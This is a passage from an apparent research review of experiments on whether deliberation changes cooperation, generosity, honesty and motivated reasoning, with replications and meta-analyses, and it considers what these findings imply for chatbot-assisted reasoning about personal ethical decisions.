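A larger meta-analysis in 2020 covered 82 experiments and 29,315 participants. It included the 21 replications and most of the experiments Rand had pooled, and it counted all participants, whether or not they had complied. The effect of intuition was smaller but still statistically significant, and it came almost entirely from six experiments that had told people to rely on emotion.

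| Experiments pooled | Extra cooperation when experimenters promoted intuition (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, only people who complied | 6.1 |
| *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, everyone | 4.2 |
| 2020 meta-analysis, all 82 experiments | 2.2 |
| 2020 meta-analysis, without the six emotion experiments | 1.0 |
| 2020 meta-analysis, preregistered experiments only | 0.8 |

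Neither of the last two figures differs significantly from zero. The true effect could still be around one point, but a single experiment would need about 50,000 participants to detect that reliably. The typical experiment in this literature has a few hundred, so one that finds a significant effect has probably overestimated its size.

Results were also much more consistent without the six experiments. Across all 82, about 62% of the variation in results reflected real differences between experiments and the rest was chance. Without the six, that share fell to about 20%. Most of the disagreement came from one unusual method, whereas Rand had argued that results vary because intuition affects different people differently.

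### Hearts and brains

Gärtner, Tinghög and Västfjäll (2020), in *Inducing Cooperation with Emotion*, used this method on 1,828 people chosen to represent the Swedish population. Their data went into the 2020 meta-analysis. They told one group that many people connect the heart with good decisions, and asked them to choose by "relying on your heart". Another group read the same text with the brain in place of the heart, and a baseline group read neither. Everyone then played several games for real money, including a prisoner's dilemma and a dictator game, and decided how much to give to charities. On average, people in the heart group made the cooperative choice 69% of the time, compared with 59% in the brain group.

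The instructions may have worked because participants took them as hints about how to behave. "Use your heart" sounds like a request to be kind, and "use your brain" like a warning not to let anyone take advantage of you. A ten-second limit doesn't suggest either. The 2020 meta-analysis considers this explanation more likely, but it also discusses another: telling people to use their hearts may be the only method that really makes them rely on intuition.

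Gärtner and colleagues have some evidence that the instructions changed how people thought. The heart group reported relying more on emotion and less on deliberation. In a gambling task unrelated to kindness, 63% of them chose the better odds, compared with 70% of the brain group. But people who were trying to do as the experimenter asked might have followed their hearts in that task too. The heart group was only about 6% faster, so the instructions hardly changed how long people thought.

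Compared with the baseline group, people told to use their brains cooperated less, whether they normally relied on intuition or deliberated. Telling people to use their hearts increased cooperation only among those who normally deliberate.

Rand defended the hypothesis in a 2019 meta-analysis, after seeing an early version of the one published in 2020. He argued that the early version's main analysis wrongly excluded games in which players move in turn, and that many null results came from experiments whose participants had ignored or misunderstood the instructions. In the published version, adding the excluded games made no real difference, and effects were not noticeably larger in experiments with better compliance. The 21 laboratories had also found no effect among participants who understood the game.

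Rand may still be right that better experiments would find more of an effect, as the one by Isler and colleagues did. But the social heuristics hypothesis gave no reason to expect that telling people to rely on their feelings would work when time pressure and distraction did not. If only that instruction produces a clear effect, the evidence supports the narrower claim that people cooperate more when encouraged to rely on their feelings.

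### Giving

Someone who contributes to a common pot may hope that others will do the same, but a dictator who gives money away can't gain from it. The social heuristics hypothesis might therefore hold for giving but not for cooperation, or the reverse.

*Altruism, Fast and Slow?* (Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens, 2018) pooled 55 experiments with 10,898 people. About two-thirds of the experiments were dictator games and the rest were donations to charity, all with real money. The experimenters promoted intuition by putting people under time pressure or cognitive load, tiring them beforehand, or encouraging them to trust their intuition. The pooled effect size was −0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.03. If donations varied as much as they did in the £97 lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues, an effect of that size would mean people gave about 70 pence less when acting on intuition.

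None of the four methods had a significant effect when its experiments were pooled separately. In 43 of the 55 experiments, the confidence interval included zero. Of the other 12, eight found that promoting intuition made people more selfish and four that it made them more generous.

An average near zero could still hide opposite effects on different people. In a 2016 meta-analysis of 22 experiments with 4,366 people, Rand and colleagues had argued that promoting intuition makes women, but not men, more generous, and they connected this with the social roles that women and men learn. Fromell and colleagues added 37 experiments to most of the same data and found that promoting intuition had no significant effect on women and made men less generous, though chance could fairly easily explain the result for men. A difference between groups that changes this much with more data is a poor basis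 for predicting how anyone will respond to advice.

Fromell and colleagues then tested whether intuition and deliberation conflict, without assuming which one favours generosity. If people have to restrain either a selfish or a generous impulse, choosing should tire them. Some participants played a dictator game in which the best option for them was the worst for the recipient, while others played a version in which the same option was best for both. Everyone then did a Stroop task, which requires naming the colour of a word's letters while ignoring the colour the word spells. Those who had played the first version did not perform noticeably worse. A small decision about money may be too easy to tire anyone, so this is weaker evidence than the pooled experiments, but it is consistent with them.

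Deliberation may matter more when people feel more for one recipient than another. In 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic studied the *identifiable victim effect*, people's tendency to give more to one named person in need than to a large group described by statistics. Participants could donate part of their pay for completing a survey. When the researchers explained the effect beforehand, people gave less to a named girl and no more to the anonymous victims, so thinking made their giving more consistent but reduced the total.

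In 2023, Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated two of these experiments with a larger sample. Their participants didn't favour the named child, so the replication couldn't test whether deliberation reduces that preference. This puts the original finding in doubt, but the donations in the replication were hypothetical, whereas the original participants gave away money they had just earned. A repeat with real donations would be a fairer test.

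### What people do with more time

Time may make so little difference on average because people seldom change their minds by thinking. Bago, Bonnefon and de Neys (2021) tested this directly in *Intuition rather than deliberation determines selfish and prosocial choices*. Participants first had to answer quickly under cognitive load, and could then reflect for as long as they wanted before giving a final answer. Across seven studies with various economic games, most people whose final choice was generous had made the same choice at first, as had most people whose final choice was selfish.

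This counts against both simple accounts, that people learn to control selfish impulses and that they talk themselves out of generous ones. People seem to differ in their intuitions, and most stick with their first answer. The method may somewhat exaggerate how often they do, because people may not want to contradict an answer they have just given. But Bago and colleagues offer a good explanation of why hurried and delayed groups behave so similarly.

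Time does affect how much people find out before they choose. In *The Games We Play*, Teoh and Hutcherson (2022) hid the amounts of money on the screen, and participants had to uncover them with the mouse. Each participant chose repeatedly between an even split of $100 and another division, usually one that was better for one person and worse for the other. Some played a dictator game, and others played a version of the *ultimatum game*, in which the partner can reject the choice and leave both players with nothing. Participants had either three or ten seconds to choose in the first experiment (100 people), and either one and a half or ten seconds in the second (204 people).

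Under time pressure, dictators became more likely to look at their own payoff first, though this change was clear only in the larger experiment. Players in the ultimatum game became more likely to look at their partner's payoff first, because they needed the partner to agree. People's first looks were correlated with their choices. When hurried dictators looked at the partner's payoff first, their odds of choosing the generous option were about 4.5 times as high in the first experiment and twice as high in the second. With more time, the odds were about 2 and 1.2 times as high.

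Hurried dictators were less generous overall in both experiments. In the ultimatum game, time pressure made no difference in the first experiment and reduced generosity in the second. That reduction was smaller than the one among dictators, but this difference disappeared when the analysis included choices people made without looking at anything. Teoh and Hutcherson also excluded nearly half of the people they recruited, under rules they had mostly fixed in advance, for reasons such as failing comprehension checks or always giving the same answer. They didn't control what participants looked at first. Someone may look at her partner's payoff first because she already cares about the partner, in which case looking first doesn't cause her generosity. The experiments do show that a quick choice doesn't necessarily reflect character alone, since people under pressure may choose before they have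 seen what is at stake for the other person.

In *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, a review and meta-analysis, Capraro (2019) looked for a pattern across cooperation, giving, honesty, reciprocity and moral judgement. He concluded that intuition mainly favours self-preservation. People intuitively avoid harm to themselves, avoid harming others, especially when doing so might put themselves at risk, and dislike ending up with less than other people. On this view, intuition is neither generally kind nor generally selfish. Someone in a hurry might refuse to hurt a colleague and also refuse to contribute to a common pot, in case she is the only one who does. This could explain why results differ so much between kinds of decision, but Capraro fitted his framework to existing experiments, so researchers still need to test it on new ones.

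### From a ten-second delay to a chatbot

One percentage point of a $4 stake is 4 cents, so the pooled results suggest that a chatbot that only told people to think for longer would hardly change how ethically they act on average. There is little support for the idea that pausing to think makes people either more selfish or kinder.

These experiments are only loosely comparable to using a chatbot, though. They added about ten or twenty seconds to a decision about strangers and small sums, and nobody in them had just quarrelled with a partner or stood to lose a job. Sleeping on an angry email gives the anger time to fade, which a ten-second delay can't do. The employee with the taxi claim has also already had a week to think, and the first few seconds of reflection may matter more than the next few minutes.

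Most of the experimenters varied time and effort, not the quality or direction of arguments, so their results can't settle whether the improvement hypothesis or the excuse hypothesis is right about facts, arguments and verdicts. The results on hearts and brains are closer to what a chatbot does, because the experimenters changed the wording of a request. When a chatbot writes "let's look at this rationally," perhaps only to introduce a careful answer, a user could take it as permission to put herself first. This is a guess, because the Swedish experiment didn't involve a chatbot and its instruction was much blunter than ordinary advice. Researchers could easily test it by giving people the same facts and arguments with different introductions and measuring what they do with real money.

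## Experiments on lying and on the use of excuses

Claiming £38 for a taxi ride that never happened is a lie, and people may treat lying differently from keeping money they could have shared. Some researchers have therefore hurried people or slowed them down in experiments where people could gain by lying. Others have studied excuses by leaving the facts a little uncertain and watching whether people use the uncertainty to favour themselves. The findings on excuses have held up much better than those on how time affects lying.

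Research on dishonesty has a poor record. Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, analysed 286 statistical tests from 99 articles and estimated that exact repetitions would give a significant result in the same direction only 38% of the time. Journals have also retracted several papers in the field, amid allegations of data fraud. One retracted paper claimed that people report more honestly if they sign a form at the top rather than at the bottom. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), five of whom had written the original paper, found no such effect in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*.

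### The die-roll task

In the *die-roll task*, a participant rolls a die under a paper cup, looks at it privately through a small hole, and earns more for reporting a higher number. Honest reports should average about 3.5 across a group.

Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012), in *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)*, used this task to study time pressure and excuses together. Each point on the die was worth 10 shekels, about $2.50, though only some randomly chosen participants received the money. In one experiment, people rolled three times but had to report the first roll. Someone who rolled a two and then a five could report the five and feel that she was only rearranging the facts, because she did roll that number. In the other experiment, people rolled only once, which removed this excuse. In both experiments, some participants had a time limit (20 seconds for three rolls,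 eight for one) and the rest had none.

| Average report | In a hurry | No time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Three rolls | 4.56 | 3.87 |
| One roll | 4.38 | 3.42 |

Shalvi and colleagues concluded that people's first impulse is to cheat, and that they overcome it when they have time to think and no excuse for cheating. Only people who rolled the die once and were not rushed reported numbers that looked honest.

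The experiments were small, with 72 people in each analysis, and both differences between hurried and unhurried people only just reached statistical significance. The evidence that an excuse matters when people have time is even weaker. It depends on comparing 3.87 from one experiment with 3.42 from another, and chance could easily produce a gap that size in groups of about 36.

Larger tests did not reproduce the effect of time pressure. *Does Honesty Require Time?* (2020) reports two preregistered repetitions of the single-roll experiment, with 428 and 297 people. Hurrying did not significantly increase cheating in either. The paper calculates that the results were about 16 and 10 times more likely if time pressure had no effect than if it had one.

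### The deception game

In a *deception game*, one player knows something the other doesn't and can profit by misreporting it. The other player bears the loss, whereas lying about a die roll costs the experimenter a little money.

Brian Gunia and colleagues used this kind of temptation in a 2012 paper on contemplation and conversation. The Kellogg School (2011), the business school where one of them worked, announced that the odds of telling the truth were 4.5 times higher if people thought or talked about the decision first. In the experiment, 15 of the 34 people who chose immediately lied, compared with 4 of the 30 who contemplated. With so few people, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The confidence interval for how much higher the odds of lying were among those who chose immediately runs from about 1.5 to 18 times.

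The announcement also omits that conversations about morality encouraged people to tell the truth, while conversations about self-interest did not. This difference matters for chatbots. People's explanations afterwards tended to reinforce what they had done, with truth-tellers seeing the situation as a moral one and liars seeing it as a matter of self-interest. In an experiment with a similar result, reported in *Risk-taking for others* (2022), participants chose between two gambles, one better for them but riskier for somebody else. Those who had discussed the consequences with a group of peers chose the safer gamble more often than those who had reflected alone.

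Two of the researchers who favour the social heuristics hypothesis found the opposite effect of time. Capraro, Schulz and Rand (2018), in *Time pressure and honesty in a deception game*, assigned 1,389 people to one of two groups and asked them to report which group they were in. A truthful report earned the participant and a stranger 10 cents each, while a lie earned the participant 15 cents and the stranger 5. Half were under pressure to answer within five seconds, and the others had to think carefully for at least 30.

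Overall, hurried people were more honest, by about 6 percentage points. When the screen showed participants their own group number, 65.5% of the hurried ones told the truth, compared with 56.8% of those who answered after a delay. People in a hurry may just copy whatever number they see. To test this, Capraro and colleagues showed some participants the stranger's number instead, so that copying it would be a lie. Hurried people were still no less honest, with 72.5% telling the truth compared with 69.7% after a delay, a difference that chance could easily explain.

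Only 8.4% of the hurried participants met the five-second limit. The analysis included those who missed it, which avoids the selection problem that distorted the experiments on cooperation. Hurried participants still answered in about 11 seconds on average, compared with 41 for those who were not hurried.

### Whether it matters who gets hurt

Köbis and colleagues (2019), in *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty*, tried to explain these contradictions by looking at who loses from the lie. The team included Shalvi and Rand, whose experiments had produced opposing results. The team pooled 73 effects on the share of people who lied, from 12,711 participants. In the pooled studies, researchers had promoted intuition in much the same ways as in the research on giving, or by using people's native language rather than a foreign one.

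When the victim was abstract, such as the research budget, promoting intuition made more people lie. The *log odds ratio*, which is zero when a treatment has no effect, was 0.38, so the odds of lying were 46% higher. If 30% of people would lie in the comparison group, about 39% would lie when relying on intuition. When the victim was concrete, usually another participant, the log odds ratio was −0.04, not significantly different from zero. Köbis and colleagues suggested that people have an intuitive urge to profit and an intuitive reluctance to hurt somebody, and that these cancel out when the victim is a real person.

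A second meta-analysis, of 50 effects on how much people lied, showed a similar pattern. Promoting intuition increased lying by 0.26 standard deviations when the victim was abstract and made no significant difference when the victim was concrete. But only five of those experiments had a concrete victim. The more precise experiments tended to find smaller effects, and significant results were more likely to have been published, so 0.26 is probably too high.

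The data give this explanation rather weak support. Only 16 of the 73 effects in the main analysis involved a concrete victim, and the difference between concrete and abstract victims just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.052). The difference was much clearer when Köbis and colleagues kept only the seven most precise experiments, in which intuition led to more lying with abstract victims and less with concrete ones. But all four concrete-victim experiments in that subset came from Capraro's research and used his deception game. Participants in that game learn their group number only when the clock starts, so they have to work out the profitable lie in a hurry, whereas anyone doing the die-roll task can see in advance that a six pays best. The difficulty of working out the lie could therefore explain the result as well as the type of victim does.

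Thirty of the 73 experiments tired people out before tempting them, a method that larger studies have since found has little or no effect on self-control. Results varied widely even among experiments with abstract victims, and a new experiment of this kind could plausibly show anything from a large increase in lying to a large decrease.

*Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered, direct test with 764 people in China. Participants rolled three virtual dice on their phones, reported the first, and earned one yuan per point. Some believed they were sharing a pot of seven yuan with another player, who would get whatever they didn't take. Some had 13 seconds for the whole task and others had no time limit.

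| Share who cheated | 13 seconds | No time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Another player loses money | 30.9% | 29.3% |
| No other player affected | 23.0% | 20.4% |

Time pressure made no significant difference with either kind of victim. People cheated slightly more when another player would lose by it, the opposite of what one would expect if a concrete victim discouraged cheating. Cheng and colleagues suggest that sharing a pot may have made the task feel like a contest.

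Their experiment can't rule out a modest effect. The time limit sped people up by less than four seconds on average, and participants may have guessed that the app recorded their rolls. Still, the preregistered tests are larger and more reliable than most of the experiments that Köbis and colleagues pooled. They give little reason to expect that a few more seconds will make anyone more honest, and they don't suggest that more people lie when they have time to think.

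### Choosing not to know

Uncertainty about the consequences of a choice is often enough to give people an excuse. Researchers use the term *moral wiggle room* for cases where people can use such uncertainty to act selfishly without feeling or looking selfish. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) describes the game the term comes from, which Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published in 2007.

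A participant chooses between two options that pay her and a stranger. She always gets $6 from option A and $5 from option B, but there are two possible sets of payments for the stranger.

| Option | Participant | Stranger, first version | Stranger, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

When participants knew they were playing the first version, 74% gave up a dollar so that the stranger would get $5. Another group knew only that the two versions were equally likely. They could click a button to find out which one they were playing, at no cost, but 44% never clicked. Of those, 86% chose the $6. Among the people who clicked and found that they were playing the first version, 25% took the $6.

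These rates imply that the share of people making the fair choice in the first version would fall from 74% to about 48% if they had to click to learn the consequences, even though the stranger would still have $4 at stake. People who simply cared about how much the stranger got would click, since clicking is free and lets them choose better. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people have only an "illusory preference for fairness".

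The people who stay ignorant do have a defence. If they don't click, the stranger can expect an average of $3 from either option, so taking the extra dollar doesn't make the stranger worse off on average, and their fault lies in not clicking. Spiekermann also notes that some people may sincerely believe that fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help. That idea of fairness is lenient, and it is convenient for anyone who would rather not find out.

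The original experiment was small, but later studies have found the same behaviour. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed it in a double-blind version, designed so that the experimenters couldn't link choices to people. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, compiled 14 studies of the game. Between 16% and 73% of people stayed ignorant in each study, and 45% of all 3,332 participants did, almost exactly the original figure. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in this game and its variants, found that 40% avoided information they could easily have obtained. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when everyone received it.

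Some of these people may not bother to click. Grossman and Hua describe an experiment in which ignorance became much less common when participants had to choose actively whether to look, and rarer still when the information was shown unless they declined it. In another, putting the two decisions on separate screens greatly reduced ignorance. A few studies, including some in Norway and some with donations, found no sign of wilful ignorance.

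But laziness can't be the whole explanation, because people readily click to see the information when it can't oblige them to make a sacrifice. In a summary of the meta-analysis, the British Psychological Society mentions studies in which 20% to 40% of participants said they would pay to remain ignorant. In two other studies, participants first had to reveal how altruistic they were, so they could no longer pretend they would have been generous had they known. About 80% were then willing to get the information.

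The 15.6-point drop is one of the most useful numbers here for predicting what a chatbot might do, because it compares people who were given a fact with people who had to request it. If the employee's chatbot mentions unprompted that her colleague's budget paid for the taxi, she is like the people who were given the fact, but if it answers only what she asks, she can avoid the subject. The gain comes from supplying a relevant fact, not from making people think longer. This favours the improvement hypothesis for that form of help. However, the games involve one clear fact about a stranger's money, and a user can argue with a chatbot or close the chat.

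### Risk as an excuse

People can also use facts they already know as excuses. In 2016, Christine Exley published an experiment on whether people use the risk that a donation will achieve nothing as a reason not to give. She first measured how large a donation each participant valued as much as receiving $10 themselves. Participants then made choices involving lotteries. If a participant's amount was $20, for example, one lottery might give the charity a 50% chance of receiving $20.

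People discounted lotteries for risk about as much when both options benefited the charity as when both benefited themselves. But when they chose between a certain payment for one and a lottery for the other, they became more averse to risk if the lottery was for the charity and less averse if it was for themselves. An ordinary dislike of risk can't explain both changes, since participants always shifted towards the attitude that favoured keeping the money.

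In 2020, Thomas Garcia, Sébastien Massoni and Marie Claire Villeval found similar behaviour when people didn't know the odds. In later work that Grossman and Hua single out, Exley and Judd Kessler found that people make more errors in confusing problems when the errors help to justify selfishness. For example, someone may make an honest mistake in adding up what a donation would achieve, but be more likely to make it when the correct total would require her to give.

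A chatbot could remove this kind of excuse by doing the sum correctly, but it could also supply one, such as "There's no guarantee the charity will use your money well." That is true of nearly every donation, but a person who wanted to keep her money might give it more weight than she would if she were choosing between two charities.

### Self-serving views of fairness

In most quarrels, people disagree about what is fair as well as about the consequences. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues studied this in a 1995 experiment based on a real lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Participants played either the motorcyclist or the driver, read the same case materials, and tried to negotiate a settlement. Delay cost both sides money, and if they failed to agree, the amount set by a real judge applied. Before negotiating, they guessed what the judge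 had awarded and earned a bonus if they were close.

When people learned their role before reading the materials, those playing the motorcyclist guessed awards about $18,500 higher than those playing the driver, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When others learned their role after reading, the gap was only about $7,000, and 6% of pairs failed to settle. Everyone had read the same facts, so the larger gap must have come from reading them with a side to defend. A biased guess could lose people the bonus, so they were not just exaggerating to gain an advantage.

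James Konow had people stuff envelopes and then divide the joint earnings. The person dividing the money always had a higher rate of pay per envelope, for reasons everyone knew were arbitrary. As Spiekermann recounts, these people kept 59% on average. When they then divided money between two strangers in identical circumstances, with nothing to gain themselves, they still favoured the stranger with the higher rate. People who had not first divided money for themselves split it equally between the strangers. Some participants had apparently adopted a principle because it benefited them and then applied it where it didn't, much as Cushman's account of rationalization predicts. Alternatively, they may have identified with the stranger who resembled them.

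Paying people for accuracy can remove the bias. PsyPost's *Ambiguous situations make it easier to justify ethical transgressions* describes an experiment in which people interpreted ambiguous information in their own favor, but not when their pay depended on accuracy. In the lawsuit experiment, participants earned a bonus for accuracy but also had a case to win, and the bonus didn't remove the bias. Someone arguing with her partner about who owes an apology also wants to win, and usually isn't paid to be accurate.

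### Advisers who choose what to learn first

If people interpret facts more fairly before they know what they stand to gain, they could guard against bias by looking at the facts first. Silvia Saccardo and Marta Serra-Garcia tested whether people want to do this in experiments with more than 9,000 participants, published in 2023. Participants advised a client on which of two products to choose and earned a commission for recommending one of them. They could ask to see the commission before or after the information about quality. Earlier experiments by the same researchers and others had found that advisers gave more biased advice when they learned about the commission first.

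More than 40% of advisers preferred the order that made it easier to favour themselves, even if it cost them something. About 30% preferred the order that made this harder. Chance decided whether advisers got their preferred order, which made it possible to measure the effect of the order itself. The order affected their advice when it was the one they preferred. Those who wanted to stay impartial gave less self-serving advice if they saw the quality information first, but imposing this order on those who wanted flexibility did not have the same effect.

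People who use chatbots also choose the order in which they present information. The employee might describe what happened and ask what she should do, or she might start by explaining why she deserves the money. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's results suggest that some people would welcome a chatbot that assessed the facts before they said which answer they wanted, but that it might do little for people who don't want one. This is an inference from paid advice to strangers, and people may behave differently when judging their own affairs.

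### Time to think and room for excuses

The experiments on lying and on excuses suggest that time to think can help people resist temptation when the facts are clear, but that people can use it to justify themselves when the facts are ambiguous. If so, the employee would benefit from sleeping on a plainly false claim, while someone with a more debatable claim would use the night to find reasons for it.

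The evidence doesn't fit this very well. A fabricated die roll is an unambiguous lie, but the large preregistered tests found that extra time didn't reduce cheating. In Capraro and colleagues' deception game, the truth was equally clear, and people who had to think lied slightly more. The claim about ambiguity also has problems. In Shalvi and colleagues' three-roll experiment, people had an excuse, yet those with more time lied less. Grossman and Hua also report that time pressure makes wilful ignorance more common, perhaps because people in a hurry don't press the button. If people needed time to exploit wiggle room, time pressure should have made wilful ignorance less common.

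Ambiguity clearly gives people room to favour themselves, but they don't seem to need much time to use it. Declining to click a button takes no thought, and the people who read the lawsuit with a side to defend had the same materials as everyone else. Their judgement changed because they knew which conclusion would benefit them while they were still working out what was true. For reasoning assistance, this suggests that which facts a user hears, and when she hears them, matter more than how long she thinks.

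Researchers could test the original idea properly by varying both time and ambiguity in one large experiment with real money and a preregistered analysis. Shalvi and colleagues' two experiments came close to this design, but they were far too small, and one of them has failed to replicate.

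## Experiments on reasoning skill and motivated belief

The people who read the lawsuit with a side to defend tended to reach conclusions that suited them. A better reasoner might have noticed this bias and corrected it, or used her skill to build a better case for her side. This matters for AI help with reasoning because a chatbot gives its users some of the abilities of a good reasoner. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on political facts. Other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce the best-known result, that skill makes bias worse.

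### The limit on believing what one wants

In *motivated reasoning*, the conclusion a person wants affects which evidence she looks for and how she weighs it. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". They try to construct a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and they draw the conclusion only if they succeed. The bias arises because they search their memories for supporting facts and don't realise that they could have justified the opposite conclusion just as well.

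In a 1959 experiment that Kunda discusses, participants agreed to describe a boring task as very enjoyable. Their own rating of the task later moved towards that description, but not very far, from about −0.45 to 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5.

The employee with the taxi claim is under the same kind of limit. She can't persuade herself that she took a taxi, but she may be able to persuade herself that the firm owed her £38 if she remembers the unpaid evenings and forgets the afternoon she left early. This depends on the reasons she can think of, and a chatbot can supply many more. It makes persuading herself easier if it builds her case for her, but harder if it mentions the afternoon she left early, because she then has to explain that too.

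An experiment from 1979 offers limited evidence about what happens when somebody else supplies the arguments. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. After reading a single study, people on both sides moved towards its conclusion. The researchers then gave them criticisms and counterarguments. People found the criticisms more convincing when they applied to the unwelcome study, and the two sides ended up further apart. Kunda concluded that people refute unwelcome evidence if they can and accept it otherwise. The experiment is only suggestive, because it had no comparison group that went without the criticisms.

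In a 1984 follow-up, telling people to be objective did not reduce the bias, but asking them how they would have judged the study if it had found the opposite eliminated it. People seem to look for whatever a question suggests, even when they have no strong preference. Those asked whether they were extraverted remembered more extraverted behaviour than those asked whether they were introverted. The employee might remember different things if she asked a chatbot "was it fair to keep the money?" than if she asked "was it dishonest?"

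### Skin cream and gun control

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, asked why Americans disagree about facts such as whether gun control reduces crime. If they disagree because they misunderstand evidence, people who are good with numbers should disagree less. But if they interpret evidence to stay in good standing with their political group, people who are good with numbers may be better at doing this and should disagree more.

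The researchers gave 1,111 American adults a test of *numeracy*, which covers both mathematical ability and the habit of thinking carefully about numbers. Each participant then saw the results of one fictional study. Some read about a new cream for skin rashes, and others about cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example of the gun control problem with these numbers:

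| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

In the table, cities with gun control were more likely to see crime fall. Crime fell in 75 of the 298 cities with gun control, or 25%, and in 21 of the 128 without it, or 16%. Gun control can seem to increase crime at first because 223 is much larger than both 75 and 107, but the table includes far more cities with gun control than without.

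Kahan and colleagues chose their numbers so that both obvious shortcuts would lead to the wrong answer. They also swapped the column headings for some participants, which reversed the correct answer. Overall, 59% of people got it wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

When the table was about skin cream, political views made no meaningful difference, and 75% of the most numerate tenth of participants got it right. When it was about guns, only 57% of the most numerate tenth did. The researchers used a statistical model to compare people who had answered seven numeracy questions correctly with people who had answered three. The more numerate people had a large advantage only when the correct answer suited their politics:

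| Correct answer | Advantage of more numerate liberal Democrats | Advantage of more numerate conservative Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The ban reduced crime | 32 points (±20) | 3 points (±16) |
| The ban increased crime | 11 points (±20) | 21 points (±16) |

Less numerate people were 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when they liked the correct answer than when they disliked it. Among more numerate people, the gap was 45 points. The 20-point difference between those gaps has a margin of error of 16 points, so even the original data are consistent with a quite small difference.

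Kahan and colleagues think people accepted the quick answer if they liked it and looked harder if they didn't, but only the more numerate could find the mistake. Suppose a conservative and a liberal who are equally numerate look at the table above. The conservative sees that gun control seems to increase crime, as she expected, and stops there. The liberal dislikes that answer, works out the percentages and gets the right answer. A less numerate liberal dislikes it just as much but can't see what is wrong.

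More numerate participants did at least as well as less numerate ones in every version. Their answers were more divided along political lines because skill helped mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. This is a milder finding than the common summary that clever people are better at fooling themselves.

### Attempts to repeat the experiment

Other researchers soon reported that they couldn't find the effect. Kahan and Ellen Peters replied that some of these tests used small or unrepresentative samples. A guest post for the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017) questioned whether one early study that didn't find the effect, by Ballarini and Sloman, was close enough to the original to count as a replication.

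Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tried to address these objections. They recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel, which one of the original researchers had agreed was suitable. They preregistered the experiment and used the original numbers. Each participant saw a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

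People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the experiment did find bias. But the same increase in numeracy raised the chance of a correct answer almost equally, by 11.1 points when the answer was welcome and 11.0 points when it was unwelcome. In the original experiment, numeracy helped much less when the answer was unwelcome.

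The results for gun control, the original topic, leaned the other way. A welcome answer raised accuracy by 19 points among people with below-median numeracy, but by only 2 points among those above the median. This might mean that skill reduces bias, but only about 470 people saw the gun control table, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Only taxation showed a pattern like the original one, and that wasn't significant either.

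Stagnaro and colleagues also counted earlier attempts to replicate the effect. One independent team, in Australia, had succeeded, six had failed, and three had mixed results. They classed *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) as mixed, but *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a philosophical critique of the theory, lists it as a failure. Sometimes even the basic bias is absent. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 people read similar tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and Democrats and Republicans interpreted them in much the same way.

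The 2023 experiment should count for more than the original. It was twice as large, covered more topics, had a preregistered analysis, and used the kind of sample Kahan had asked for. It doesn't rule out that skill slightly amplifies bias on some topic, but there is no longer much reason to expect that.

### Desires and prior beliefs

The design also can't separate political motives from prior beliefs. People who want gun control to work usually believe that it does, so when they question a table that suggests otherwise, they may be protecting their politics or just using what they already know. Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and Rand argued in 2021 that prior beliefs could have produced the original result. Better reasoners may rely more heavily on what they already believe about a topic, not on what their political group would like them to believe.

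Relying on prior beliefs can be sensible. Suppose people misread tables like this one 40% of the time. A woman who was 80% sure that the study would favour gun control glances at the table and thinks it doesn't. The chance that the study favours gun control and she has misread the table is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The chance that it doesn't and she has read the table correctly is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. So she has probably misread it (0.32 ÷ 0.44, or about 73%) and ought to check. A man who was 80% sure of the opposite and gets the same first impression has only about a 14% chance of having misread the table, so he can reasonably move on. Both behave as Kahan and colleagues would predict, even if neither wants the study to favour a particular side.

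Researchers have tried to separate the effects of motivation from those of prior belief. In a 1987 experiment, Kunda asked people to read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but men showed no such difference. Men presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine, so the women's doubts probably came from having something to lose. Stagnaro and colleagues measured participants' beliefs about each policy as well as their politics. Political alignment still raised accuracy by about 8 points when beliefs were held constant, and agreement with prior beliefs raised it by about 6 when politics were held constant.

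*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) describes another attempt, by Celniker and Ditto, to separate the effects of beliefs and desires. Participants stated whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, and then judged the methods of a fictional study. Some knew what the study had found and others didn't. Both beliefs and desires biased their judgements. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that even this design may not separate the two completely, because people's desires can shape their beliefs and vice versa.

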